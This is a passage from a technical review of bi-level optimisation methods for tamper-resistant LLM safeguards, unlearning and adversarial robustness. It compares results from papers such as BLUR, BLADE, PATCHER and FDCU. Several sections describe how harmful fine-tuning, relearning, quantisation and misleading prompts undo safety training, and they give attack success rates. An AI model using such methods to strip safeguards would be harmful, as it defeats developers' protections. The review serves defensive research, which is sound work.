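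TamperBench does not include AntiDote or PATCHER, so the favourable results for both come from their developers and may not hold up in independent tests. According to a review by Casper and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on tamper resistance often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences have lasted only several hundred in tests by other researchers.

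*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that making a model resist fine-tuning may not protect it against other ways of getting harmful answers. PATCHER reduced the success of three kinds of misleading prompt, but the most effective still worked 53.5% of the time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

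### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering pre-training data as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into models with public weights. The developer does not have to predict how an attacker will fine-tune the model, so there is no inner problem to misspecify. TAR left knowledge in the model that even harmless biology text could bring back. If a filter has removed the relevant documents, the attacker has to find that knowledge elsewhere and teach it to the model, which should take more data and training.

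Filtering works better for keeping specialised knowledge out of a model than for making the model refuse harmful requests. A model can write a threatening letter using only ordinary language skills, and no filter could remove those skills without making the model useless. Hossain and colleagues studied only defences that rely on refusals, so TamperBench's results do not show how well filtering works. The developer also has to filter before pre-training, the most expensive stage of building a model, and would have to repeat that stage to remove anything the filter missed.

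## Putting the removal of knowledge before usefulness

A developer has to change a trained model if a filter missed a document or someone later asks the developer to delete their data. Unlearning means trying to remove chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen data, from a trained model. The forget set contains the data to remove, and the retain set contains a sample of what the model should keep. The surest method is to retrain from scratch without the forget set. This is far too expensive for a large language model, so the retrained model serves mainly as a standard for judging faster methods.

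Most of those methods fine-tune the model to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

minimise F(θ) + λR(θ) over θ

The forget loss F is low when the model no longer reproduces the forget set. The retain loss R is usually the cross-entropy on the retain set, and λ sets the weight given to usefulness.

The simplest forget loss is log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a text in the forget set. It falls without limit as p approaches zero, so training on it for too long ruins the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead uses (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p₀ is the original model's probability and β is a setting. With β = 1, this loss starts at 1.39, falls to 0.19 when p is a tenth of p₀, and never drops below zero.

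### How a sum can give up forgetting

Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, object that a fixed weight does not put forgetting first. Their example has one weight θ and these losses:

retain loss R = (θ − 2)²

forget loss F = |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|

The forget loss has its lowest value, 2, for every θ between −1 and 1. With λ = 2, the weighted sum is lowest at θ = 1.5, where the forget loss is 3 and the retain loss is 0.25. Minimising the sum therefore trades some forgetting for usefulness. A ranked formulation finds all the values that minimise the forget loss and then picks the most useful of them, θ = 1, where the retain loss is 1. No gain in usefulness, however large, could move the solution past that point.

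The weighted sum also gives θ = 1 for any positive λ up to 1, so a well-chosen weight does just as well in this example. That result depends on the sharp corner in the forget loss. If F were instead zero between −1 and 1 and (θ − 1)² above that, the sum would settle at 1.5 for λ = 1 and at 1.09 for λ = 0.1, and no positive λ would give complete forgetting. In practice, nobody knows the right weight in advance. When Reisizadeh and colleagues tracked an NPO run with λ = 1, the updates kept switching between favouring the forget loss and favouring the retain loss.

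### Two levels that share the same weights

BLUR, short for bi-level unlearning, turns the ranking into a bi-level problem:

minimise R(θ) over θ in S, where S contains every θ that minimises F

The outer problem in BLUR has no variable of its own and is optimised only over the inner problem's solutions, as in the optimistic version of a bi-level problem. BLUR needs no implicit gradient because the inner solutions don't depend on an outer variable. It does need the inner problem to have many solutions, which is plausible for a network with billions of weights.

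Removal comes first because it is often a legal or safety requirement, whereas usefulness is a matter of degree. But under a strict ranking, any loss of usefulness would be acceptable for the smallest improvement in forgetting. This is a concern with NPO because a network gives every text a probability above zero, so the loss can always fall further and S is, strictly speaking, empty. In practice, training stops after a fixed number of passes through the data.

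*OFMU* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) also puts forgetting first, but solves the problem with a penalty method and two nested loops. It adds a penalty that makes the forget and retain gradients less alike, so that forgetting does less damage to the knowledge the model should keep.

### The update rule

BLUR takes one step at a time on both losses, in the direction −u:

u = γ∇F + ∇R − (∇F·∇R / ‖∇F‖²)∇F

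The last term removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient. The first term then adds the forget gradient back with strength γ.

Suppose the forget loss F has gradient ∇F = (1, 0) and the retain loss R has gradient ∇R = (−2, 1). The losses conflict because decreasing the first weight lowers F but raises R. Adding the gradients gives (−1, 1), and a step against this sum raises the forget loss. BLUR reduces the retain gradient to (0, 1) and, with γ = 1, steps against (1, 1), which lowers the forget loss but raises the retain loss.

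The rule removes the shared part even when the two gradients agree. If ∇R were (2, 1), a plain sum would give (3, 1), while BLUR would again give (1, 1) and make slower progress on both losses. This matters less if such agreement is rare, and the gradients conflicted most of the time in the NPO runs that Reisizadeh and colleagues measured.

We can also read the rule as a weighted sum whose weight on the forget gradient changes at every step. In the conflicting example, this weight is 3. Each step requires one gradient of each loss, as with an ordinary sum.

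### What the theorem guarantees

The convergence theorem does not require either loss to be convex, which is unusual for bi-level problems. It assumes that the gradients of both losses change at a limited rate and that a single constant bounds both losses and their gradients everywhere. The loss log p breaks the second assumption because it has no lower bound, and cross-entropy can break it because it has no upper bound.

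If the step size shrinks as the planned number of steps T grows, the average squared length of the forget gradient falls in proportion to 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. The bound that also includes the squared length of u falls only as T^(−1/4), so a tenfold reduction takes ten thousand times as many steps.

These results lead to a point where the forget loss is flat, which may not be its minimum. BLUR aims to satisfy ∇F = 0 and ∇R + ζ∇F = 0 for some number ζ. If both hold exactly, ∇R must also be zero, and Benfield and colleagues' equations for spam filters have the same problem. In the smooth version of the example, the correct answer is θ = 1, but the retain loss has slope −2 there, so no ζ satisfies the conditions. They can hold only in the limit, as ζ grows without bound. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, whereas the experiments estimated them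 from small batches.

### Results on three benchmarks

TOFU is a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues started with a Llama model of about one billion weights trained on all of them, then removed 5% or 10% of these authors. Forget quality measures how closely the result resembles a model never trained on the removed authors, with 1 as the best score. BLUR with NPO's forget loss scored 0.80 when 5% were removed and 0.91 when 10% were, compared with 0.40 and 0.08 for NPO itself. Its usefulness scores of 0.52 and 0.55 were higher than NPO's but lower than the 0.57 and 0.58 of SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. The original model's usefulness score was 0.60.

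The experiments on WMDP, the questions about hazardous knowledge, used Zephyr-7B-beta and also included BLUR with the losses from RMU. The table shows accuracy, and random guessing on WMDP scores 25%.

| Method | General knowledge | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1% | 63.7% | 44.0% |
| SimNPO | 47.1% | 41.6% | 32.2% |
| NPO | 40.0% | 42.5% | 28.3% |
| BLUR with NPO's losses | 48.4% | 27.6% | 26.5% |
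| RMU | 57.1% | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| BLUR with RMU's losses | 57.0% | 26.9% | 26.6% |

The comparison with RMU is the cleanest because BLUR uses the same losses and only combines them differently. Their settings are also close. With plain gradient steps, both methods would multiply the forget gradient by 0.00005, but RMU would multiply the retain gradient by 0.06 and BLUR by 0.04. Some of BLUR's 4.3-point advantage on biosecurity could therefore come from its smaller retain step.

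The third benchmark, MUSE, tests how well a model forgets news articles or the Harry Potter books. BLUR did better than NPO on the news articles, but Reisizadeh and colleagues had tuned BLUR's learning rate and used a published one for NPO. BLUR's rate was 2.5 times as high, and their own tests showed that BLUR did not work well at the lower rate. MUSE also measures whether an observer could tell that the model had once trained on the articles. The ideal score is 0, and BLUR scored 109.5, almost the same as NPO's 109.4.

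### A less favourable re-run

In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) reran BLUR with five random seeds as a baseline for their own method. The table compares the two sets of results for the news articles. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how well the model answers questions, so lower is better for forgotten articles and higher is better for retained ones.

| Method | Forgotten, BLUR paper | Retained, BLUR paper | Forgotten, re-run | Retained, re-run |
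|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | 55.0 | 32.4 | 55.2 |
| NPO | 43.9 | 37.5 | 51.7 | 43.5 |
| SimNPO | 46.2 | 35.9 | 62.8 | 51.3 |
| BLUR with NPO's losses | 29.0 | 46.7 | 30.2 | 27.4 |

BLUR forgot as much as before but retained far less. On TOFU with 10% of the authors removed, its usefulness averaged 0.09, compared with the 0.55 reported in the BLUR paper. The standard deviation was 0.14, so at least some of the runs ruined the model. Developers of a rival method may not have found BLUR's best settings, but a method that depends so heavily on its settings is hard to use.

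BLADE reverses the two levels. Its inner loop takes a few steps to repair the model's performance on the retain set, then its outer loop takes one step to forget. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that forgetting in the inner loop would do damage faster than the outer loop could repair it, because the inner loop runs several steps for each outer one. Reisizadeh and colleagues, however, had found the reversed order worse.

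BLADE's forget loss rewards uncertainty about the next word only up to a threshold, after which its gradient is zero. The outer problem also limits the retain loss, with a penalty that rises quickly when the model exceeds the limit and falls slowly afterwards. In a test on the Harry Potter books with one seed, the full method had an overall score of 0.823. Moving forgetting to the inner loop reduced this to 0.506, but removing the inner loop left it at 0.819. Without the limit on the retain loss, the score fell to 0.233. On this benchmark, then, nearly all of the benefit came from the constraint and almost none from the second level. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues expect the inner loop to matter more where the forget and retain sets overlap heavily, and report consistent gains from it on the news articles.

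The overall score is also flawed, because it rewards suppressing answers more than a model that never trained on the removed data would. On TOFU with 10% removed, BLADE scored 0.803 and the retrained model 0.677. The retrained model can still produce a few phrases that match the right answer, and the score penalises it for that.

### Searching for data that is hard to forget

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, use two levels to test unlearning methods. Most tests remove a random sample of the training data, and results vary with the sample. Fan and colleagues instead search for the worst case. With wᵢ = 1 if image i is in the forget set and 0 otherwise, the problem is:

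minimise w₁ℓ₁(θ(w)) + w₂ℓ₂(θ(w)) + … over w, where θ(w) is the model after unlearning the chosen images

The number of chosen images is fixed. A low outer loss means the model still classifies them well after it has supposedly forgotten them.

The inner solver uses only the sign of each gradient, so the response drops out of the hypergradient, as it does in the sign-based unrolling described earlier. Apart from the effect of a small penalty on w, each outer update favours the images with the lowest loss after the latest unlearning run.

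The search still finds an extreme set. Fan and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without a random tenth of the images, and the new network misclassified 5.28% of them. A network retrained without the worst-case tenth misclassified none of the images left out. Retraining removes all influence of the missing images by definition, so the network can classify these images without having seen them. Fan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the remaining images are about as good for training as subsets picked by specialised selection methods.

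The useful measure of an unlearning method is its gap from retraining, averaged over four metrics of forgetting and accuracy. SalUn, which trains selected weights on false labels for the forget set, had the smallest gap on random forget sets, at 1.89 points, but its gap on the worst-case set was 24.51 points. A test for traces of training data classified 96% of the forgotten images as unseen, compared with none for the retrained network. The false labels had made the network respond abnormally to ordinary images, which is itself a sign of unlearning.

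Testing on the worst-case set alone cannot show that a method changes the network too little, so a fair evaluation also needs random sets. One method that fine-tunes only the last layers had a gap of 4.36 points on random sets but only 0.08 on the worst-case set, because leaving the network almost unchanged was right for that set.

### Erased or only suppressed

The forget loss measures a model's answers, and different weights can produce the same answers. Suppose one part of a network adds 3 to the score of a hazardous answer. Unlearning can reduce that contribution to zero, or it can leave it unchanged and make another part subtract 3. Both give the same forget loss, but in the second case, further training that disturbs the subtracting part would bring the answer back. Both are equally good solutions to BLUR's inner problem, and the outer problem might even select the second if it does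 less harm to other abilities.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, attribute much of the fragility of unlearning to this kind of suppression. Their method, FDCU, identifies weights that do not promote the unwanted answer and cuts their updates by about 95%. It also protects weights that matter for general knowledge. They tested FDCU by retraining the unlearned models on 20% of the forget set. After unlearning by simple gradient ascent on the forget set, retraining raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on biosecurity questions from 37.6% to 52.4%. After unlearning with FDCU, retraining raised it only from 31.9% to 32.5%.

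An ablation on refusals supports the explanation. Without the limit on suppressing weights, a small Qwen model refused 90.5% of harmful requests before retraining and 81.2% after. With the limit, it refused 91.0% before and 88.6% after, so the limit made little difference before retraining. However, the retraining changed only small adapters in two kinds of layer, and TAR's record shows that results can depend heavily on an attack's strength and settings. An earlier method, CIR, also came within a point of FDCU on biosecurity after retraining.

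Retraining a model on forgotten examples can teach it those examples again, so a good test has to distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrains a model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and measures its knowledge of the remaining examples. In a second test, it retrains the model on 1,000 harmless instructions. It runs both tests at several learning rates and reports the largest recovery.

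### Simpler optimisers and more durable forgetting

*Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the unlearning losses the same and changed only the optimiser. It replaced the usual Adam optimiser with alternatives including signSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and a zeroth-order method, which computes no gradients. The zeroth-order method shifts the weights a little in a random direction, then in the opposite one, and compares the losses. If a shift of 0.01 gives a loss of 2.10 in the first direction and 2.06 in the opposite one, the estimated slope in the first direction is (2.10 − 2.06) / 0.02 = 2.

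On average, these estimates follow the gradient of a smoothed loss, which averages the original loss over small random changes to the weights. The optimiser therefore tends to find weights that can change slightly without undoing the forgetting. Lang and colleagues also tried a hybrid that alternates 20 Adam steps with 20 zeroth-order steps.

The table shows scores on the Harry Potter benchmark with NPO's losses, before and after 100 steps of retraining on part of the forget set. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a min-max method that trains the model to withstand the small change to its weights that would do the most damage.

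| Optimiser | Forgotten, before | Forgotten, after | Retained, before | Retained, after | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 59.4 | 36.8 | 66.9 | 50.5 | – |
| Adam | 0 | 34.8 | 53.7 | 51.0 | 18.9 |
| SAM | 0 | 22.5 | 35.2 | 46.0 | 35.9 |
| signSGD | 0 | 20.6 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 17.7 |
| Zeroth-order | 23.9 | 16.4 | 36.6 | 21.1 | 22.8 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 54.8 | 38.5 | 21.9 |

With Adam, forgetting appeared complete, but 100 steps of retraining brought the score to within two points of the model without unlearning. signSGD did slightly better than SAM in half the time. The zeroth-order method's low final score is less impressive than it looks, because the method removed less knowledge to begin with and its score on retained knowledge also fell to 21.1 after retraining. The hybrid gave the strongest result, since the model could still answer other questions while its score on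 the forgotten material stayed at zero.

The hybrid did not always prevent forgotten material from returning after retraining. On the news articles, with a forget loss of log p, its score on that material rose from 25.7 to 40.0, compared with 30.9 to 48.2 for Adam. General abilities also declined on the Harry Potter benchmark with NPO, where the average score on three tests of common sense, truthfulness and science fell from 36.2 to 25.2 with the hybrid and to 27.2 with Adam.

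Forgetting can also be reversed without retraining. Storing the weights in 4 bits each, a common way to save memory, raised the Adam-trained model's score for reproducing the books' text from 0 to 48.5. The score was 15.6 for signSGD and stayed at 0 for the hybrid.

Lang and colleagues' hybrid is better described as alternating between two optimisers than as the leader–follower game they present, with the zeroth-order optimiser as leader. Both optimisers update the same weights to reduce the same unlearning loss, and neither update accounts for the other's response. The hybrid's success therefore does not come from a bi-level formulation.

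### A pointwise constraint in place of a worst case

*Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs* (Rezkellah and Dakhmouche, 2025) compares ways of making small changes to a model's weights. The max-min version looks for the change that best protects the model against the worst possible prompt. The pointwise version takes one misleading prompt at a time and makes the smallest change that keeps a layer's output at least a distance ε from the vectors that represent forbidden words.

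For one forbidden word and one linear layer, a formula gives the smallest sufficient change to the weights, without a search over prompts. Suppose ε is 1 and the output is 0.6 away from the forbidden vector. The output has to move by 0.4, so if the layer's input has length 2, the smallest sufficient change has size 0.2.

Rezkellah and Dakhmouche report that the pointwise version performed better than the max-min version and needed less computation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it reduced the attack success rate from 11% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 30% to 5.9% for Mistral-7B. On their own set of forbidden words, however, a simple reminder in the prompt protected Llama better, with an attack success rate of 2% compared with 5.5% for the pointwise version. They report that the max-min version barely improved on no defence, but the main results tables give no figures for it. A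 poor result could also mean that the solver failed to find the worst prompt, in which case it would be weak evidence against the formulation.

The evidence for unlearning is much weaker than the evidence for resistance to misleading prompts. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche measure unlearning by perplexity, which rises as a model assigns a text a lower probability. For forbidden words in their own dataset, Llama's perplexity rose from 6.5 to 7.7. The typical probability of each token therefore fell from about 15% to 13%, so the model was still far from forgetting the words.

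### Whether BLUR survives relearning

No published work appears to test BLUR for relearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues mention in their introduction that retraining can recover forgotten information, but they do not test this. Lang and colleagues' paper and the FDCU paper both cite BLUR but do not test it. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did re-run BLUR, but the relearning weakness they describe is in BLADE. They suggest that their optimiser stops as soon as the traces of the forgotten text are gone, with no safety margin.

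BLUR's forgetting may well be easy to reverse, because its main version uses the same forget loss as the NPO model that recovered almost completely in 100 steps. Its inner problem, unlike TAR's, also does not include someone retraining the model, so nothing in the formulation favours weights that resist relearning. Success straight after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed, as it was for the backdoors that returned after a few poisoned images. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses the time a model takes to relearn as a separate measure, and reports that methods with good scores on the usual measures can still be vulnerable. Running that kind of test on both BLUR and an equally carefully tuned ordinary weighted sum would show whether putting forgetting first makes it last longer.

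## How much of the gain is due to the bi-level formulation

A bi-level method usually differs from its baselines in several ways, so a higher score is not enough to tell which difference produced it. The method optimises a different objective, and its gradient may account for how the inner solution changes with the outer variables. It often also uses more computation, a set of trusted examples or more careful tuning, any of which could also improve a single-level method.

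Some comparisons in earlier sections suggest that the second level contributed little. Random example weights came within a point of learned ones on CIFAR-10, smaller batches helped IRMv1 about as much as switching to BLOC-IRM, and BLADE did almost as well on the Harry Potter benchmark without its inner loop. But these comparisons all changed more than the gradient. Testing the hypergradient itself requires training twice with the same objective, data and settings, once with the response term and once without it.

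### What the methods differentiate

Removing the response term leaves a gradient only if the outer variable also appears directly in the outer loss. This holds in adversarial training, where the loss depends directly on the model's weights. In example reweighting, the validation loss depends on the example weights only through the trained model, so the gradient would be zero. TAR's safety loss likewise depends on the released weights only through the fine-tuned model. TAR therefore uses the first-order approximation that the fine-tuned weights shift by exactly as much as the released ones.

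The table shows how the main methods treat the response when they update the outer variable.

| Method | Outer variable | Inner response | What the update ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-BAT | Model weights | Included | How the reference point depends on the weights |
| BETA-AT | Model weights | Held fixed | Shifts in colour values inside their limits |
| I-BAU | Model weights | Approximated in five solver iterations | Much of the response in flat directions |
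| SAU | Model weights | Held fixed | The whole response |
| Ren and colleagues' reweighting | Example weights | Unrolled through one step | The effect of further training |
| SEAL | Example scores | Replaced by a penalty | The second model, in the main experiments |
| BLOC-IRM | Features | Unrolled through one step | The effect of further steps |
| TPGM | Distance limits | Included along one line | How earlier limits changed the path of training |
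| TAR | Released weights | First-order guess | How the attack's path changes with its starting point |
| PATCHER | Released weights | First-order guess | The same, and changes in the attack between refreshes |

Of the six methods in the table that defend against an attacker or a hidden trigger, only Fast-BAT and I-BAU estimate the response. The results for the other four may support their objectives, but they are not evidence that the hypergradient helps. In BETA-AT, for example, Robey and colleagues changed the attacker's objective and widened its search, so any benefit must come from those changes.

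### Fast-BAT and the missing ablation

The effect of Fast-BAT's response term would be easy to test because the term has its own learning rate. Setting that rate to zero would remove the term and change nothing else. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a run, but four of their other experiments come close to it.

The first experiment varied the learning rate of the response term at a budget of 16/255. Accuracy under PGD peaked at 27.69% when this rate was 1.25% of the main one, and fell to 20.53% at 0.8% and 21.42% at 2.5%. However, three of the four accuracies are identical to those in another experiment, where λ changed as well. The size of the attack step depends on λ, so if these are the same runs, the attack changed along with the response term, and the results are not good evidence that the term matters.

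The second experiment added the curvature of the network's own loss to the response. Accuracy under PGD rose from 48.83% to 49.13% at 8/255 and from 27.69% to 27.82% at 16/255, while each epoch took 35% longer. The first gain is about twice the standard deviation between runs, and the second is less than one standard deviation. The simpler version already matches the inner problem in Fast-BAT, which has a constant curvature of λ. The extra curvature seems to add little for the longer training, but both versions include the response, so this comparison doesn't show how much the response itself contributes.

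The third is the most informative. Fast-BAT normally takes one gradient step to find its reference point z, then computes the attack from there. Zhang and colleagues also tried random noise as z, as in Fast-AT. The table gives the results at 16/255.

| Method | Reference point | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | Random noise | 44.15% | 21.83% |
| Fast-BAT | Random noise | 43.42% | 21.25% |
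| Fast-BAT | One gradient step | 68.16% | 27.69% |

When Fast-BAT used the same kind of reference point as Fast-AT, it did no better than Fast-AT, even though it still included the response term. So at this budget, the response term alone did not prevent the collapse, and the extra gradient step was essential. However, the other settings may have suited Fast-BAT's usual reference point better, and there is no matching test at 8/255, where Fast-AT does not collapse.

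If the extra step explains the whole gain, training on two-step PGD should do about as well as Fast-BAT. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison too, with five runs of each method. Fast-BAT led by about three points under AutoAttack, scoring 44.86% against 41.73% at 8/255 and 18.18% against 15.40% at 16/255. However, its clean accuracy was 3.8 points lower at 8/255 and 1.6 points lower at 16/255. The response term may explain Fast-BAT's lead under AutoAttack, but the two methods also differ in step size and in whether they use the gradient or only its sign.

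An ablation could show that Fast-BAT's response term helps, but not whether it helps by anticipating the attacker or by smoothing the loss. With the attack held fixed, the term is the same as the gradient of a penalty on steep slopes in the loss, so someone could derive the same update from a single-level problem with that penalty.

### A direct comparison in meta-learning

A cleaner comparison of gradients comes from meta-learning, which concerns fast learning and not robustness. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) looks for starting weights θ from which a network can learn a new task from a few examples:

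minimise over θ the average validation loss of φ₁(θ), φ₂(θ), …, where φᵢ(θ) is the result of fine-tuning θ on task i

TAR's problem has the same structure, except that the developer wants the fine-tuning to fail.

For their 2023 tutorial, Zhang and colleagues implemented four ways of solving the MAML problem. First-order MAML uses the same approximation as TAR. Sign-MAML fine-tunes with only the sign of each gradient entry. The original MAML unrolls the fine-tuning steps, and iMAML computes the implicit gradient by the conjugate gradient method.

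The table shows accuracy on new tasks, averaged over five runs, and training time in minutes. Each Omniglot task has 20 classes of handwritten characters, and each Mini-ImageNet task has five classes of small photographs. The columns give the number of training examples per class.

| Method | Omniglot, 1 | Omniglot, 5 | Mini-ImageNet, 1 | Mini-ImageNet, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 90.62%, 2.71 | 96.44%, 2.99 | 46.39%, 4.32 | 54.45%, 4.93 |
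| Sign-based | 91.75%, 2.85 | 97.79%, 2.91 | 47.73%, 4.51 | 55.12%, 4.72 |
| Unrolled | 95.65%, 4.71 | 98.42%, 4.94 | 48.77%, 15.5 | 55.72%, 15.9 |
| Implicit | 95.99%, 3.64 | 98.63%, 3.85 | 49.31%, 11.6 | 54.71%, 13.3 |

On Omniglot with one example per class, the implicit gradient cut the error rate from 9.4% to 4.0% but took about a third more training time. On Mini-ImageNet it gained 2.9 points but took 2.7 times as long. With five examples per class on Mini-ImageNet, it beat the first-order method by only 0.26 points, within the variation between runs. In that setting, the sign-based method did slightly better than the implicit one in about a third of the time.

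Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained networks to decode radio signals from new devices. With one example per symbol, unrolling reached 98.84% accuracy and the first-order method 94.46%. With 20 examples, they reached 99.66% and 99.17%. The implicit method's accuracy was between the two in both cases, although it took the longest.

The tutorial cites Sign-MAML's lead over first-order MAML on the image tasks as evidence for unrolling. But sign-based steps do not respond to small changes in θ, so the fine-tuned weights equal θ plus a fixed displacement, and the first-order approximation is exact for Sign-MAML. Both methods therefore use the same formula for the outer update and differ only in how they fine-tune. Sign-MAML's lead suggests that the choice of inner optimiser matters, or that the approximation works better when it is exact, but it does not show that a more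 elaborate gradient helps.

These results show that the response can matter a great deal, at least when each task has very few examples. They don't show how the methods compare at equal training time, because the first-order method did not get the extra time. With 11.6 minutes on Mini-ImageNet, someone could train the first-order method for 2.7 times as long or try several settings.

It is also unclear how far the meta-learning results apply to tamper resistance. An attack on a language model may run for thousands of steps, and the first-order approximation can become less accurate in sharply curved directions as the attack gets longer. This is a reason to test the response term in TAR, but we can't predict the outcome from the meta-learning results.

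### Ablations on language models

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, which introduces PATCHER, reports the most detailed ablations for a tamper-resistance method. They mainly test the simulated attack. Raising α, the weight that PATCHER's loss gives to the attacked model, from 0.1 to 1 steadily reduced attack success after harmful fine-tuning, so training against a simulated attack helps. But at α = 1, training became unstable and the model sometimes gave incoherent answers.

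Other ablations suggest that PATCHER can work with a fairly rough estimate of the attack. Its parallel version uses attacked models from a few rounds earlier, and its attack success rate on AdvBench was similar to the ordinary version's. But reusing each attack vector for 1,000 steps instead of 200 roughly doubled the attack success rate. Updating the attack more often can therefore help, even without a derivative of the attacker's response.

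Training time does not explain PATCHER's lead over the other methods that simulate attacks. PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with 2.50 for TAR and 3.32 for Booster. It also used less memory, at 44 gigabytes compared with 71 for TAR and 54 for Booster. Ordinary safety training took only one hour, so a fairer comparison would run it for 2.25 hours as well, perhaps on more varied examples.

None of these experiments compares the first-order update with a full hypergradient. Unrolling a 300-step attack on a model with 1.5 billion weights would take far too much memory if it stored every intermediate set of weights. But researchers could run the comparison on a much smaller model with a 20-step attack, then lengthen the attack to see whether the difference grows.

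### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

A defence can also appear to work because the attack used to test it is too weak. With gradient masking, for example, harmful changes to the input still exist, but the model's gradients no longer help an attacker find them.

Suppose a classifier receives one brightness value and changes its answer at 0.55. An image has a brightness of 0.48, and an attacker who may change it by up to 0.08 can succeed by moving it to 0.56. If the defender rounds every input to the nearest tenth, the original value becomes 0.5 and the altered one 0.6, so the same attack still works. But rounding makes the output flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero there. PGD therefore stays at its random starting point and succeeds only if that point is in the top sixteenth of the permitted range.

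An adaptive attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, which leads straight to 0.56. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used this and related techniques to test nine recent defences. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

Standard attacks can miss such a weakness because they are not tailored to the particular defence. Gradient masking can also be unintentional. In catastrophic overfitting, for example, the outer optimisation distorts the loss surface until a one-step attack fails. In the re-test of TAR, much of the protection came from unstable gradients early in fine-tuning, and more careful training settings overcame it.

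Zhang and colleagues checked Fast-BAT for masking by attacking it with alterations built on undefended networks. It would have been a sign of masking if these had done more damage than alterations built with the model's own gradients, but they did much less, as they did against the three other methods tested. However, this check can detect only extreme masking. The alterations from undefended networks lowered Fast-BAT's accuracy by less than two points, so a model would pass even if masking hid most of its weaknesses. Alterations built on another robust network would make a more demanding test.

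AutoAttack gives better evidence because one of its four attacks uses no gradients. At 8/255, Fast-BAT's accuracy was 3.64 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The drop was 3.62 points for Fast-AT and 3.58 for training on seven-step PGD. If Fast-BAT relied on masking more than the other two, its drop would probably be larger. The PGD test, which Zhang and colleagues call adaptive, is adaptive only in that it uses the model's own gradients. An attack designed for Fast-BAT might, for example, take larger steps to get past the area where the response term has flattened the loss.

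### What a certificate adds

An attack can prove that a model has a weakness, but not that it has none. Fast-BAT's 45.19% accuracy under AutoAttack means that the model was wrong, or that AutoAttack could make it wrong, on 54.81% of the test images. The remaining images may still have harmful alterations that AutoAttack did not find. A certificate can rule this out for a particular image by proving that no alteration up to a stated size changes the model's answer.

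Randomised smoothing can provide such certificates for large networks. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the answer "cat", and p is above one half, the answer cannot change for any alteration shorter than:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

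R is the length of the alteration, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise of 0.25 gives a radius R of 0.32 when colour values are scaled from 0 to 1.

The guarantee works because a small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of it still overlaps with the original cloud. In the worst case, an alteration of length r reduces the share of "cat" answers to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. For r = 0.2 in the example, at least 68% of the copies still get the answer "cat". This worst-case share falls to one half at r = R. The argument does not depend on gradients or on how clever the attacker is.

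The exact value of p is unknown, so the software classifies many noisy copies and computes a lower bound on p. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so certified accuracy is measured as the share of images for which the answer is both correct and certified at the chosen radius. This figure is a lower bound on the smoothed model's robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of a sampling error, while the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

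The lower bound can be far too low to be useful. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting each by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74. A radius of 0.32 covers every attack that shifts each value by up to about 1.5/255, but not all attacks with the usual limit of 8/255. Even if the network gave the same answer for 100,000 noisy copies, noise of 0.25 would give a radius of only about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. Smoothing also requires running the network thousands of times for each certificate.

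Smoothing and adversarial training can work together, as in earlier work that Zhang and colleagues mention. But the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier and to alterations within the radius. Certifying that a language model stays safe after fine-tuning would be much harder, because an attacker who has the weights can change them by any amount.

### A checklist for experiments

A convincing test of a bi-level method would meet six conditions:

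1. Run the method with and without the response term, and keep the objective, the search and the settings the same. If removing the term would leave no gradient, compare a first-order guess with a more exact response. A separate comparison with a well-tuned sum of losses is necessary to test the objective.

2. Give every method the same total computation, including the time for tuning and for training any extra model. Otherwise, longer training could explain the gain. Memory also matters, since PATCHER's parallel version saves time but needs 91 gigabytes in total.

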